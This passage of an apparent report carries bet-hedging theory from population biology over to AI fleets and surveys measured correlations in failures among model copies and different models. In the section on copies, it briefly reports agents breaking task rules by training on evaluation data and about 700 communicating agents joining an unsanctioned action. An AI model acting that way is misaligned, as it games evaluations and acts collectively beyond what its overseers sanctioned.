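| Death rate λ | Risk per bad spell, N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Increase in N that halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 2 times |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4 times |
| 10 | 63% | 40% | 25% | About 1,000 times |
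| 100 | 95% | 91% | 87% | About 10³⁰ times |
| Instant death | 100% | 100% | 100% | None is enough |

In the simulations by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues, the extinction rate did fall approximately as a power of population size. The derivation is still a simplification, because it ignores chance births and deaths among the last few individuals and assumes that each bad spell begins with a full population. A real population may not have recovered from the previous spell.

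Ovaskainen and Meerson discuss species that decline to extinction once they fall below a critical size, for instance because individuals can no longer find mates. A bad spell then only has to reduce the population to that size to doom it. With λ = 1 and a critical size of 20, a population of 100 has a 20 per cent extinction risk per bad spell, compared with 1 per cent if it had no critical size. A fleet that needs a minimum number of working copies to provide its service would be in a similar position.

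A split helps by lowering the death rate in the later part of a bad spell, when only slow individuals are left. In the main simulations, fast individuals die at a rate of 1 in bad spells and slow ones at 0.1. A group of 80 fast individuals would shrink to one after about 4.4 time units, and a group of 20 slow ones only after about 30. Roughly one bad spell in 80 lasts at least 4.4 time units, but only one in ten trillion lasts at least 30. A single long spell is therefore very unlikely to kill a full population with this mix. The greater danger is a series of bad spells with too little time to recover between them.

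Extinction risk in these simulations is lowest when almost every newborn is slow. In the earlier model, an almost entirely slow population was the most likely to die out. The results differ because the slow types differ. In the newer model, the slow type reproduces at a rate of 0.2 in good spells and dies at a rate of only 0.1 in bad ones, so it can make up its losses on its own. When Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues instead gave each type one environment in which it thrived and one in which it died quickly, the risk was lowest with about half the newborns of each type.

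#### When extra numbers give no protection

As the death rate λ increases, the time needed to kill everyone shrinks towards zero and the risk per bad spell rises towards 1, whatever N is. If bad spells last L time units on average, the risk is N^(−1/(λL)), so doubling their average length raises the risk as much as doubling the death rate.

In more general models, too, population size can stop affecting extinction risk. Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii (2008), in *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment*, found that this happens when strong environmental noise changes slowly. Ovaskainen and Meerson give the average time to extinction in this case as approximately exp(r²/2v), where r is the growth rate of a small population and v is the variance of the noise. The formula does not include population size. The time to extinction depends instead on how long conditions take to become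 bad enough to stop growth altogether.

Yahalom, Steinmetz and Shnerb (2019), in *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment*, likewise describe an "inactive" phase in which the carrying capacity doesn't affect the time to extinction. That time increases only with the logarithm of the initial population, so starting with a million individuals instead of a thousand doubles it.

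A shared failure mode in an AI fleet resembles instant death. If one fault stops every fast copy at the same moment, 10,000 fast copies are no safer than ten, and avoiding total loss depends entirely on the slow copies. Suppose that the conditional failure probability c is 0.1, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the same event also stops the whole slow variant, and that each slow copy has a separate 10 per cent chance of being out of order for an unrelated reason. Once the fast copies have failed, the chance of total loss is 19 per cent with one slow copy, 10.9 per cent with two and 10.1 per cent with three. In this example, a second slow copy helps considerably and a third adds very little. Reducing the risk below 10 per cent would require a lower c, because copies of the slow variant also fail together, however many there are.

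### Small populations without bad spells

In a large population, hedging helps only if many individuals fail together. A small population can also die out because several individuals happen to die around the same time, and a split can reduce that risk too.

Xue and Leibler (2017), in *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations*, examine the problem in constant conditions. Suppose that individuals reproduce at a rate b and die at a lower rate d, and let q be the probability that the descendants of one founder die out. The first thing that happens to the founder is death, with probability d/(b + d), or reproduction, with probability b/(b + d). After reproduction there are two individuals, and both of their lines have to fail. So

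q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d),

and the solution below 1 is q = d/b.

A type that grows faster can therefore be a riskier founder. In Xue and Leibler's example, the fast type has b = 2 and d = 1, and the slow type has b = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The fast type's growth rate, b − d, is 1, and the slow type's is 0.4. But the fast founder's line has a 50% chance of dying out, compared with 20% for the slow founder's.

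This risk falls quickly as numbers increase. With ten fast founders, the chance that every line fails is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The split is therefore most useful to a population that repeatedly restarts from very few individuals. Xue and Leibler model a species that spreads over many patches of habitat, each with room for 100 individuals. A single migrant founds each new colony. When migration is rare, most occupied patches are full, and the species spreads fastest if its founders are good at surviving, so the slow type does best. When individuals move constantly, the species behaves like one large population and the fast type does best. Between these extremes, a mixture of the two types spreads faster than either alone, even though conditions never change.

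Hedging can be more valuable when numbers are small or conditions change. In *Stochasticity enhances the gaining of bet-hedging strategies in contact-process-like dynamics*, Hidalgo, Pigolotti and Muñoz (2014) compared a safe strategy, a risky one and a combination of the two. They found that the benefits of combining them were much larger when environmental or demographic noise was strong.

#### How long persisters delay extinction

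Even a population that fills its habitat will eventually have a fatal run of deaths. Lohmar and Meerson (2011), in *Switching between phenotypes and population extinction*, calculated how much bacterial persisters delay it. In their model, ordinary cells die at a rate of 1 and reproduce at a rate of 1 + δ when there is plenty of room, so δ is the margin by which births exceed deaths. Persisters neither reproduce nor die, and cells switch between the two states only rarely. Γ is the ratio of persisters to ordinary cells, and K is the total number of cells once the population has settled. Compared with K ordinary cells, a population of the same total size that includes persisters has an average time to extinction that is longer by a factor of about

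exp[KδΓ/(2(1 + Γ))].

With K = 1000, δ = 0.1 and Γ = 0.1, the population has about 909 ordinary cells and 91 persisters. The exponent is 1000 × 0.1 × 0.1/2.2 = 4.55, so the population lasts about 94 times as long.

Persisters have this effect because they have to switch back before they can die. In the formula for the time to extinction, each ordinary cell adds δ/2 to the exponent and each persister adds δ, twice as much. Turning 91 of the 1,000 cells into persisters therefore has the same effect as adding 91 ordinary cells.

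In constant conditions, this split extends survival most in populations that were already unlikely to die out soon. By the same formula, 1,000 ordinary cells would last about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, cell lifetimes even without the 94-fold extension from persisters. With only 100 ordinary cells, the average time is about 150 lifetimes, and the same proportion of persisters extends it by a factor of just 1.6. Both figures for 100 cells are rough, because the formula is meant for large values of Kδ and keeps only the exponential term.

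Persisters are much more useful in a catastrophe, which Lohmar and Meerson model as a period without any reproduction. If it lasts five times an ordinary cell's average lifespan, about seven of 1,000 ordinary cells would survive it. By the rule for founders, each survivor's line then has a 9 per cent chance (1 − 1/1.1) of lasting, so the population dies out slightly more than half the time. If 91 of the 1,000 cells are persisters and almost none switch back during the catastrophe, the risk of extinction falls to about 1 in 10,000.

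Lohmar and Meerson's formula gives an improvement of similar size. For catastrophes that last much longer than an ordinary cell's life but much shorter than a persister's dormancy, the formula squares the factor of 94, giving nearly 9,000. Persisters that switch back often provide less protection, because they become ordinary cells before the catastrophe ends. In constant good conditions, very frequent switching removes the benefit altogether.

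Persisters have no drawback in this model. Limited room slows the reproduction of ordinary cells only, so adding persisters does not reduce the number of ordinary cells. Lohmar and Meerson also consider only whether an established population survives, not how quickly it grew. By their formula, it is therefore best to have as many persisters as possible within the range where the formula applies. They suggest that future work could add a drawback by letting persisters compete with ordinary cells. A fleet would have this drawback from the start, since a slow copy takes up computing capacity that the operator could have used for a fast one.

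## What share should be slow, and when does the split fail?

The best share of slow members depends on the goal and on whether the population has room to grow. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues, who cap their simulated population at 100, find that growth is fastest when about 80 per cent of newborns are fast, but that extinction is rarest when almost none are. Even a well-chosen share can fail, because a small group may happen to contain no slow member, or competition may remove the safer strategy before the shock arrives.

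### One share for growth, another for survival

In the capped model, a population with only fast members has no net growth, because they die exactly as fast in bad spells as they multiply in good ones. A slow-only population grows, but it gains only about 22 per cent in an average good spell and loses about 10 per cent in an average bad one. Most of a mixture's speed therefore comes from its fast members.

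The two goals are closer together in the version of the model where each type is a specialist for one environment.

| What the second type does | Fast share of newborns for most growth | Fast share of newborns for least extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly, survives bad spells well | About 80% | Almost none |
| Thrives in one environment, dies quickly in the other | About 80% | About 50% |

These are shares of newborns, and the shares in the living population can be quite different. If 80 per cent of a population is fast when a bad spell begins, about 62 per cent is fast after 1 time unit, and only 7 per cent after 4.4.

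Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues tested which share natural selection would favour by letting one birth in a thousand produce a mutant with a new, random share, which its descendants inherited. Populations capped at 100 settled, on average, between the share best for growth and the share best for survival, almost regardless of where they started. The average moved towards the share best for growth when the cap was higher, and towards the share best for survival when it was lower. The mutation rate had much less influence than the cap, and small mutations led to much the same result as large ones.

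A rough formula explains why size matters so much. The weight of a given share in the long-run average is proportional to

e^(N × g) / (r + m),

where N is the cap, g is the growth rate with that share, r is the extinction rate, and m is the rate at which successful mutants replace it. Suppose that one share grows faster than another by 0.05 per time unit. With N = 20, this multiplies its weight by e¹, or 2.7, so a rival with a third of the extinction rate can match it if mutants are rare. With N = 200, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Extinction rates fall only as a power of N, so no realistic difference in safety could make up for that. The formula gets the direction right in both versions of the model, but in the version with two specialists the simulated populations had to be much larger than it predicts before growth won.

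Safe shares also succeed in small populations partly because of how the simulations treat extinction. When a population dies out, a new one replaces it and the record continues, so a share that lasts longer fills more of the record. A single population that dies out is not replaced, so it cannot go on to evolve a safer share.

### Why a limit on numbers favours the slow type

An almost all-slow population was the safest in the capped model, but it was the most likely to die out in the simulations by Dávila-Romero and colleagues, where numbers could grow without limit. The slow type differs between the two models, but the cap alone would probably be enough to produce this reversal.

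Without a cap, a population that survives its first few bad spells can grow to hundreds of thousands, and then even a long run of bad luck is unlikely to kill it. An almost all-slow population that only breaks even stays small and remains at risk. With a cap of 100, every population stays small. Growth still helps a population recover after a bad spell, but it can't make the population any safer once it is back at the cap. How far numbers fall in bad spells therefore matters more.

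A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. We can take the growth rates Λ and the spreads D from the uncapped model and let the logarithm of population size follow the same kind of random walk, but stop it from rising above L = ln 100. The average time for a full population to fall to one individual is then

(D/Λ²)(e^(ΛL/D) − 1) − L/Λ,

or L²/(2D) if there is no growth. This gives about 32 time units for the strategy that grows fastest, 123 for the one that was safest without a cap, and 530 for the almost all-slow one. Chance deaths among the last few individuals would shorten all three times. They would reduce the longest to roughly 250, which would still leave it well ahead. The same strategy thus goes from worst to best when the population can no longer grow. A fleet with a fixed computing budget is closer to the capped case.

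### A mixture can help even if conditions never change

Xue and Leibler found that a mixture can be best even without bad spells when single individuals start new groups. The benefit depends on how often individuals move.

In their example, the species spreads fastest with both types at a dispersal rate of 0.002 per individual. At that rate, a full patch of 100 sends out one migrant about every five time units. At their average growth rates, fast individuals would fill a patch in about 5 time units and slow ones in about 12, so both fill time and a colony's chance of survival strongly affect how fast the species spreads.

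An all-slow species does best at rates far below 0.001, and an all-fast one already does best at 0.01. The mixture therefore does best in a fairly narrow range, with an upper limit somewhere between 0.002 and 0.01. Some combinations of birth and death rates have no such range, and the best choice switches directly from all slow to all fast.

Xue and Leibler then let each patch switch, independently of the others, between good conditions and hostile ones in which fast individuals die at a rate of 10. Whether this makes mixtures more useful depends on how much individuals move. If they move constantly, they are always scattered over many patches, so the species as a whole experiences average conditions. It should then be all fast if patches are good more than about 94.5 per cent of the time, and all slow otherwise. Here again, independent risks leave a large population with little to hedge.

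### A small group may have no slow member

Many organisms become one type or the other at random, so a small group can end up with no slow members. In the earlier example, the population grows fastest with 73.3 per cent fast members. If each of 10 individuals is fast with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that none is slow is 0.733¹⁰, or 4.5 per cent. With only 3 individuals, it is 39 per cent. The next bad period wipes out a group with no slow members.

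A small group can lower this risk by making more of its members slow. In this example, bad periods occur 20 per cent of the time, and a group of 10 that draws its members' types at random each period has a 0.9 per cent risk of extinction per period. If each member has only a 50 per cent chance of being fast, the risk falls to 0.02 per cent, but the long-run growth factor also falls, from 1.95 to 1.81. An operator can avoid the random draw by assigning three of ten copies to the slow variant.

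*Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population* examined a related problem in bacteria. The researchers moved groups of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 cells to a medium without the amino acid tryptophan, where a group could grow only if at least one cell switched by chance into a suitable state. They watched 12 groups of each size for a week under each condition. Large groups made up for slow switching because more cells meant a greater chance that at least one would switch in time.

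#### The mix itself fluctuates

Most small groups contain both types, but rarely in the intended proportions. *Effect of Compositional Fluctuation on the Survival of Bet-hedging Species* (Zhou and Xue, 2022) studies the harm this causes. In its model, a dormant type always has a fitness of 1, while an active type has a fitness of 5 in good years and 0.2 in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally likely, and growth is fastest when half the individuals are dormant.

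A group of two that aims for this half-and-half split has an average fitness of 3 in a good year if it gets one member of each type. But if each member draws its type at random, the average is 5 a quarter of the time, 3 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The geometric mean of these values, weighted by how often they occur, is only 2.59. In bad years, the geometric mean is 0.52 instead of 0.6. The group loses about 14 per cent of its growth factor in either kind of year because its composition varies.

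Zhou and Xue isolated this effect by letting a species with two types compete against a uniform one. They gave the uniform species the mixed species' target average fitness in each kind of year, so the two differed only in whether their composition could fluctuate. The mixed species started with 10 per cent of the total population, and without these fluctuations it would have had a 10 per cent chance of taking over. Its actual chance was always lower, and the disadvantage was equally large for total populations from 20 to 160.

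The uniform species hedges conservatively, so the result favours conservative hedging over a split, at least when the two are otherwise equal and individuals draw their types at random.

A smaller group also benefits less from a split to begin with. In a group of n individuals, the variance of average success is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where σ² is the variance of one individual's success and ρ is the correlation between individuals. If a split reduces ρ from 1 to 0 and leaves σ² unchanged, it removes 99 per cent of the variance for a group of 100, 90 per cent for a group of 10, and only half for a group of two. This fits the finding by Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, that evolution favours diversified hedging in smaller populations only if individuals' fortunes are more strongly correlated.

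### Competition can remove the safer strategy

In Libby and Ratcliff's simulations, each disaster removes one of two types. A strategy that would have survived on its own can disappear when it competes with a riskier one. Strategies differ in P, the probability that a newborn has the opposite type from its parent. A high P is safer because it keeps both types present.

Libby and Ratcliff first simulated each strategy alone for 100,000 rounds. Fewer than 1 per cent of populations died out at P = 0.1, but all of them did at P = 0.025 or below. They died out because a disaster could leave them with a single type, and the next disaster could strike that type before they had produced enough of the other.

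The outcome was very different when two strategies shared the 1,000 places, and it depended on how often disasters hit the same type again. When each disaster was equally likely to hit either type, frequent switching won. When it hit the same type as the previous one 99 per cent of the time, P = 0.01 won, although populations with this strategy always died out when alone. A strategy with P = 1 was safe alone, but it won less than 1 per cent of its contests against P = 0.01.

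Frequent switchers lose because they keep producing offspring of the type that is under attack. The next disaster kills these offspring, and both strategies compete for the empty places. During a long run of disasters that strike the same type, two strategies gain places of the surviving type in the ratio (1 − P₁) to (1 − P₂), so a strategy with P = 1 gains none. Once it is rare, random deaths eliminate it. The winning strategy dies out later, when a disaster strikes the type that had been surviving.

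This can happen because competition acts faster than disasters do. Populations with P = 0.01 took at least ten times as long to die from disasters as to eliminate their rivals. When Libby and Ratcliff made ordinary deaths 100 times rarer, competition slowed enough that the frequent switchers usually won.

They also let switching rates evolve. In 1,000 simulations where disasters usually hit the same type, populations evolved towards P = 0.01, and all died out. When each disaster was equally likely to hit either type, populations evolved towards P = 1, and only six died out.

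Whether small populations evolve towards safety depends on which acts first, extinction or competition. In the capped model by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues, small populations evolved safer strategies because extinction was frequent enough to interrupt competition, and new populations kept replacing the dead ones. In Libby and Ratcliff's model, competition had time to finish before extinction, and nothing replaced the populations that died. When Libby and Ratcliff connected populations by migration, two were enough to keep rare switchers going in every case they tried, because survivors from one population could resettle the other.

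Libby and Ratcliff expect competition to have a stronger effect if one type also reproduces more slowly, as persisters do, because each dormant cell takes up a place that a growing cell could have used. An operator can prevent this by keeping the shares fixed, but after years without a shared failure, cutting the slow variant could still look like an easy saving.

### Shocks can be too rare for selection to notice

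Even without such a contest, natural selection may be too weak to maintain a hedge against rare events. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, give two approximate conditions for evolution to favour hedging by a ratio of at least R:

sN > ln(R) and θN > √R.

Here N is the population size, θ is the rate at which the rare environment occurs, and s is the advantage of having switched when it does. In a population of 100, hedging is favoured ten to one only if s is at least 0.023 and the rare environment occurs at least once in about 32 generations. In a population of 10,000, once in about 3,200 generations is enough.

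The first condition is easy to meet if the event is a catastrophe, because s is then large. The second is harder for a small population, because no advantage is large enough to make up for an event that hardly ever happens. If the rare environment does not occur for a long time, hedgers can disappear by chance or because hedging slightly lowers their fitness. A small population may therefore lack a hedge that would have saved it, so the absence of hedging in nature is weak evidence that hedging would not have helped.

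### Growth rate is an incomplete measure of success

In most of the theory, the best share is the one with the highest geometric mean, and so the highest long-term growth rate. Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, pointed out that biologists derived this measure for infinite populations, whose long-term evolution is certain. In a finite population, a genotype with the higher geometric mean can still lose by chance.

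The strategy with the higher geometric mean fitness may be less likely to win. *Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) challenges the classical rule that hedging evolves if and only if it has the higher geometric mean. According to a summary in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025), Weissman et al. found that the favoured strategy reverses at a population size of about 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01. The classical rule is presumably safer for larger differences or populations.

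Tal and Tran defend the growth-maximizing share, but they agree that an infinite time horizon is unrealistic and that a population can die out on the way to a high average. So they model a contest between two lineages over a fixed number of generations. A lineage wins if it never falls below an extinction threshold and ends up larger than its rival, or if only the rival falls below the threshold. Each lineage starts at a random size so that a tiny difference in growth does not decide every contest.

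The growth-maximizing share is the equilibrium of this contest, so if both lineages use it, neither can improve its chances by changing. This holds for any number of generations if there is no extinction threshold. It also holds if the winner is the first lineage to reach a certain size. But the growth-maximizing share isn't always the best reply to a rival that uses a different share.

In simulations, low extinction thresholds left the equilibrium unchanged, but higher ones could move it to another share, split it into several equilibria or eliminate it. Tal and Tran's defence is therefore strongest when extinction is unlikely, and is of little use for populations that are usually close to dying out.

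Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito measure survival directly by simulating populations that start with 100 individuals and have no competitors, then counting how many populations survive for a given number of generations. In one example, parents divide their offspring between a safe habitat, where numbers shrink by 2 per cent per generation, and a better but riskier one, where they grow by 20 per cent two thirds of the time and shrink by 30 per cent the rest of the time. The geometric mean growth rate is highest with about 85 per cent of offspring in the risky habitat. The simulations also favour a split, but the best proportion depends on the number of generations, so the geometric mean is a useful but inexact guide here.

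In their most striking result, by contrast, the mixed population eventually falls behind a specialist. Two kinds of year are equally likely, and each specialist multiplies by 1.0 in the kind that suits it and by about 0.6 in the other. A half-and-half mixture of the two specialists multiplies by about 0.8 every year, which gives it a higher geometric mean than either. More of the mixed populations survive for the first 30 generations, but after about 40 the better of the two specialists is ahead.

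This example is weak evidence against hedging, because all the populations are heading for extinction. The growth factors match those of the dry-year and wet-year specialists in Starrfelt and Kokko's table, where they were only relative values. Okabe and colleagues use them as actual growth factors, so the populations shrink by about a fifth per generation. After 40 generations, mixed populations average about a hundredth of an individual, so almost all of them are extinct. Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulations to see the difference among the few survivors.

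In a shrinking population, variation can delay extinction. A population that loses a fifth of its members every year has almost no chance of lasting, but one with very good and very bad years may get a lucky run of good ones. Okabe and colleagues confirm this with three populations that have the same geometric mean growth rate, about 0.775. After 15 generations, the one with the most variable growth is the most likely to be alive. In a population that grows on average, variation makes early extinction more likely.

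The geometric mean therefore cannot rank strategies for survival by itself. Okabe and colleagues also divide the average logarithm of the growth factor by its standard deviation, and this ratio follows their survival results more closely. The exponent Λ/D in the formula for extinction risk also combines growth with variation. Neither measure accounts for how many offspring each individual has. In one of the two models by Okabe and colleagues, the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, and in the other every individual has none, one or two. Survival differed between the models even when the average growth factors were the same, because a small population's survival depends heavily on how often an individual leaves no offspring.

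## Do copies of one model fail together?

Copies of one model fail on the same tasks far more often than independent systems would, but they do not behave identically. In one experiment with a coding model, when one run failed at a task, four more runs all failed too about 65 per cent of the time. Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks, though the tendency is usually weaker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) and the Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) both treat such correlated failure as a hazard of systems with many AI agents.

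### What copies share and what makes them differ

Copies have the same weights, so they share blind spots, but two copies given the same task can still act differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing it at random from the likely candidates. Each token influences all the later ones, so a small difference can grow into a different plan.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The runs typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the text. In one example, two runs of the same model had to change a component of the web framework Django, and their reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved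 the task.

This happened with the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, at zero. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware divides up the work, can change its pick when two tokens are almost equally likely. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks, or 11.5 per cent, flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

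Copies in a real fleet also differ in their instructions, their tools, and the files or conversations they are working with. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors, unstable outside services and timeouts among the reasons repeated runs differ. Some of these can also make copies fail together, for example when every copy relies on the same search service and it goes down.

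A model's weak spots can be narrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests 18 models on families of four similar prompts, with six attempts at each prompt. When one of the 12 best models failed at all in a family, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three every time. A copy may therefore avoid a failure because its prompt is slightly different. But many models often fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Of the 108 attempts at that prompt, 78 failed, compared with 11 failures across the other three prompts combined.

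### How often every run fails

If runs were independent, they would rarely all fail at a task that one run usually solves. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 failed 36.5 per cent of the time. Five independent runs would all fail on about 0.6 per cent of tasks (0.365⁵), but the measured figure was 23.8 per cent. *GameLogicBench* (2026), in which three newer models programmed the rules of games, allows the same comparison for three runs.

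| Model | Runs per task | One run fails | All fail, if independent | All fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 36.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 65.6% | 12.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 3 | 54.6% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 | 65.3% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 65.3% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

Correlation also makes it more likely that all runs succeed. All five Devstral-2 runs succeeded on the same 49.1 per cent of tasks, whereas five independent runs would be expected to all succeed on about 10 per cent. On another 27 per cent, some runs succeeded and others failed, so a second attempt by the same model is often worth making.

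The strongest current models still repeatedly fail some tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents had to keep building on their own code, each model had four attempts at each of 69 long tasks, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model. It is hard to tell from a few runs whether a model will always fail a task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs, but notes that a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task would still fail all eight runs 43 per cent of the time.

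When a collection of systems is large enough, few tasks go unsolved by all of them. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 leaderboard runs from three years, covering 111 models, on the same 500 software-repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. The average run solved 53 per cent of the tasks, but only 27 tasks went unsolved in every run. Some of the later models were much better than the earlier ones, so this doesn't show that two equally good models would fail on different tasks.

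Misbehaviour can be just as uneven among copies. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, for instance by training on examples meant for evaluation. The AI evaluation group METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another. About 700 of them joined one unsanctioned action, though several models were running.

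Most of these experiments gave every run the same task, but the copies in a fleet usually work on different tasks, so a shared blind spot stops the whole fleet only if its trigger reaches every copy at about the same time. A faulty update to their shared instructions could do that, as could a malicious text that all copies read. The experiments measure how likely copies are to respond alike to a trigger, but not how often a trigger reaches them all at once.

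### How many independent copies is a fleet worth?

The usual way to express correlation among copies is an *effective number*, the number of independent copies whose average result would vary just as much. It follows from the earlier formula for the variance of a group's average success, σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Here ρ is the correlation between two copies' failures, and n independent copies would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the first expression gives

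n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 copies and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of independent copies is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more copies hardly changes this number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Copies can have a high ρ without influencing one another at all. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that when copies answer separately, ρ measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the tasks:

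ρ = (variance of the failure probability across tasks) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the average failure probability. If a model had the same chance of failing at every task, ρ would be 0. If it always solved some tasks and always failed the others, ρ would be 1, and a thousand copies would be worth no more than one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured ρ for 13 fairly small open models on mathematics and knowledge questions. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across models, so 30 copies of a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. ρ is probably lower for modern agents, because most of the tested models had to answer before they could reason. The two that reasoned first had an average ρ of 0.66, against 0.81 for the rest. Raising the temperature did not help much. It lowered ρ for one model, but majority votes were no more accurate, because most of the added variety was different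 wrong answers.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested models in a setup closer to how people use agents. They ran the models, most with web search, up to 64 times on each question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At those values, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only 1.3 to 3.3 independent ones.

#### Why the effective number cannot give the chance of total loss

The effective number describes only how much the average varies, and fleets with the same ρ can have very different chances of losing every copy. If each copy fails 10 per cent of the time, ten independent copies would all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion, but that figure can't be assumed to hold for 1,000 copies with an effective number of 10.

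Two fleets of 1,000 copies can have the same ρ and effective number but differ in how often all copies fail together. In the first fleet, a common cause decides the fate of all copies at once in 10 per cent of periods, and stops them all in a tenth of those. In the remaining periods, each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. All copies therefore fail together in 1 per cent of periods. In the second fleet, copies fail independently within each period, with a probability of 0.5 per cent in half of the periods and 19.5 per cent in the other half. They almost never all fail together. In both fleets, each copy fails 10 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.1 and the effective number is about 10.

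*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by language models, also notes that in a panel of three, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three are right. An operator who wants to know the chance of total loss therefore has to estimate it directly.

Copies with a low ρ can also fail almost all the time. In the tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, the lowest correlation, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the hardest set of questions, and it answered only 6.6 per cent of them correctly. At that accuracy, two independent copies would both fail 87 per cent of the time.

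### Do different models fail together?

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a leaderboard of 349 mostly open models, where questions had up to ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random guessing.

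Models from the same company were more alike, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An operator who buys the two best models may therefore get a pair that makes similar errors.

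Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared the probabilities that models assign to each answer and subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In the simplest version, two unrelated models that are each right 80 per cent of the time would both be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent. More capable models again made more similar mistakes.

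The 60 per cent figure is easy to misread as the conditional failure probability c. It is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are already wrong, while c is the chance that the second fails at all when the first has failed. For two models with the same failure rate p, the definition of correlation gives

c = p + ρ(1 − p).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority opinion of 100 people. The models erred on 32.5 per cent of the items on average, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For a typical pair, the chance that one model errs when the other does (c) is therefore about 59 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent if their errors were unrelated.

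All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The effective number for this panel is 2.18, but two independent models with the same error rate would both be wrong on about 105 items. The effective number therefore overstates the risk of total failure for this panel, although it misses almost all of that risk in the fleet with a common cause.

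Other groups of models give similar correlations, with one exception. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software. The exception is *Unanimously Bullish*, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were almost always right or wrong together about a given stock on a given day. Their majority vote was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent if the models had been independent.

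| Group | Correlation ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.64–0.93 | 1.07–1.53 |
| Five small models from different developers (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.54 | 1.58 |
| Five models classifying software (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 |
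| Three models predicting stocks (*Unanimously Bullish*) | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The tasks differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. They suggest that a handful of different models is worth more than 30 copies of one, but far less than a handful of independent models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 31.7 per cent of the variation in whether coding agents succeeded, and the model explained less than 3 per cent. Most of the remaining variation was specific to a single attempt at a single task.

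#### Which differences between models matter?

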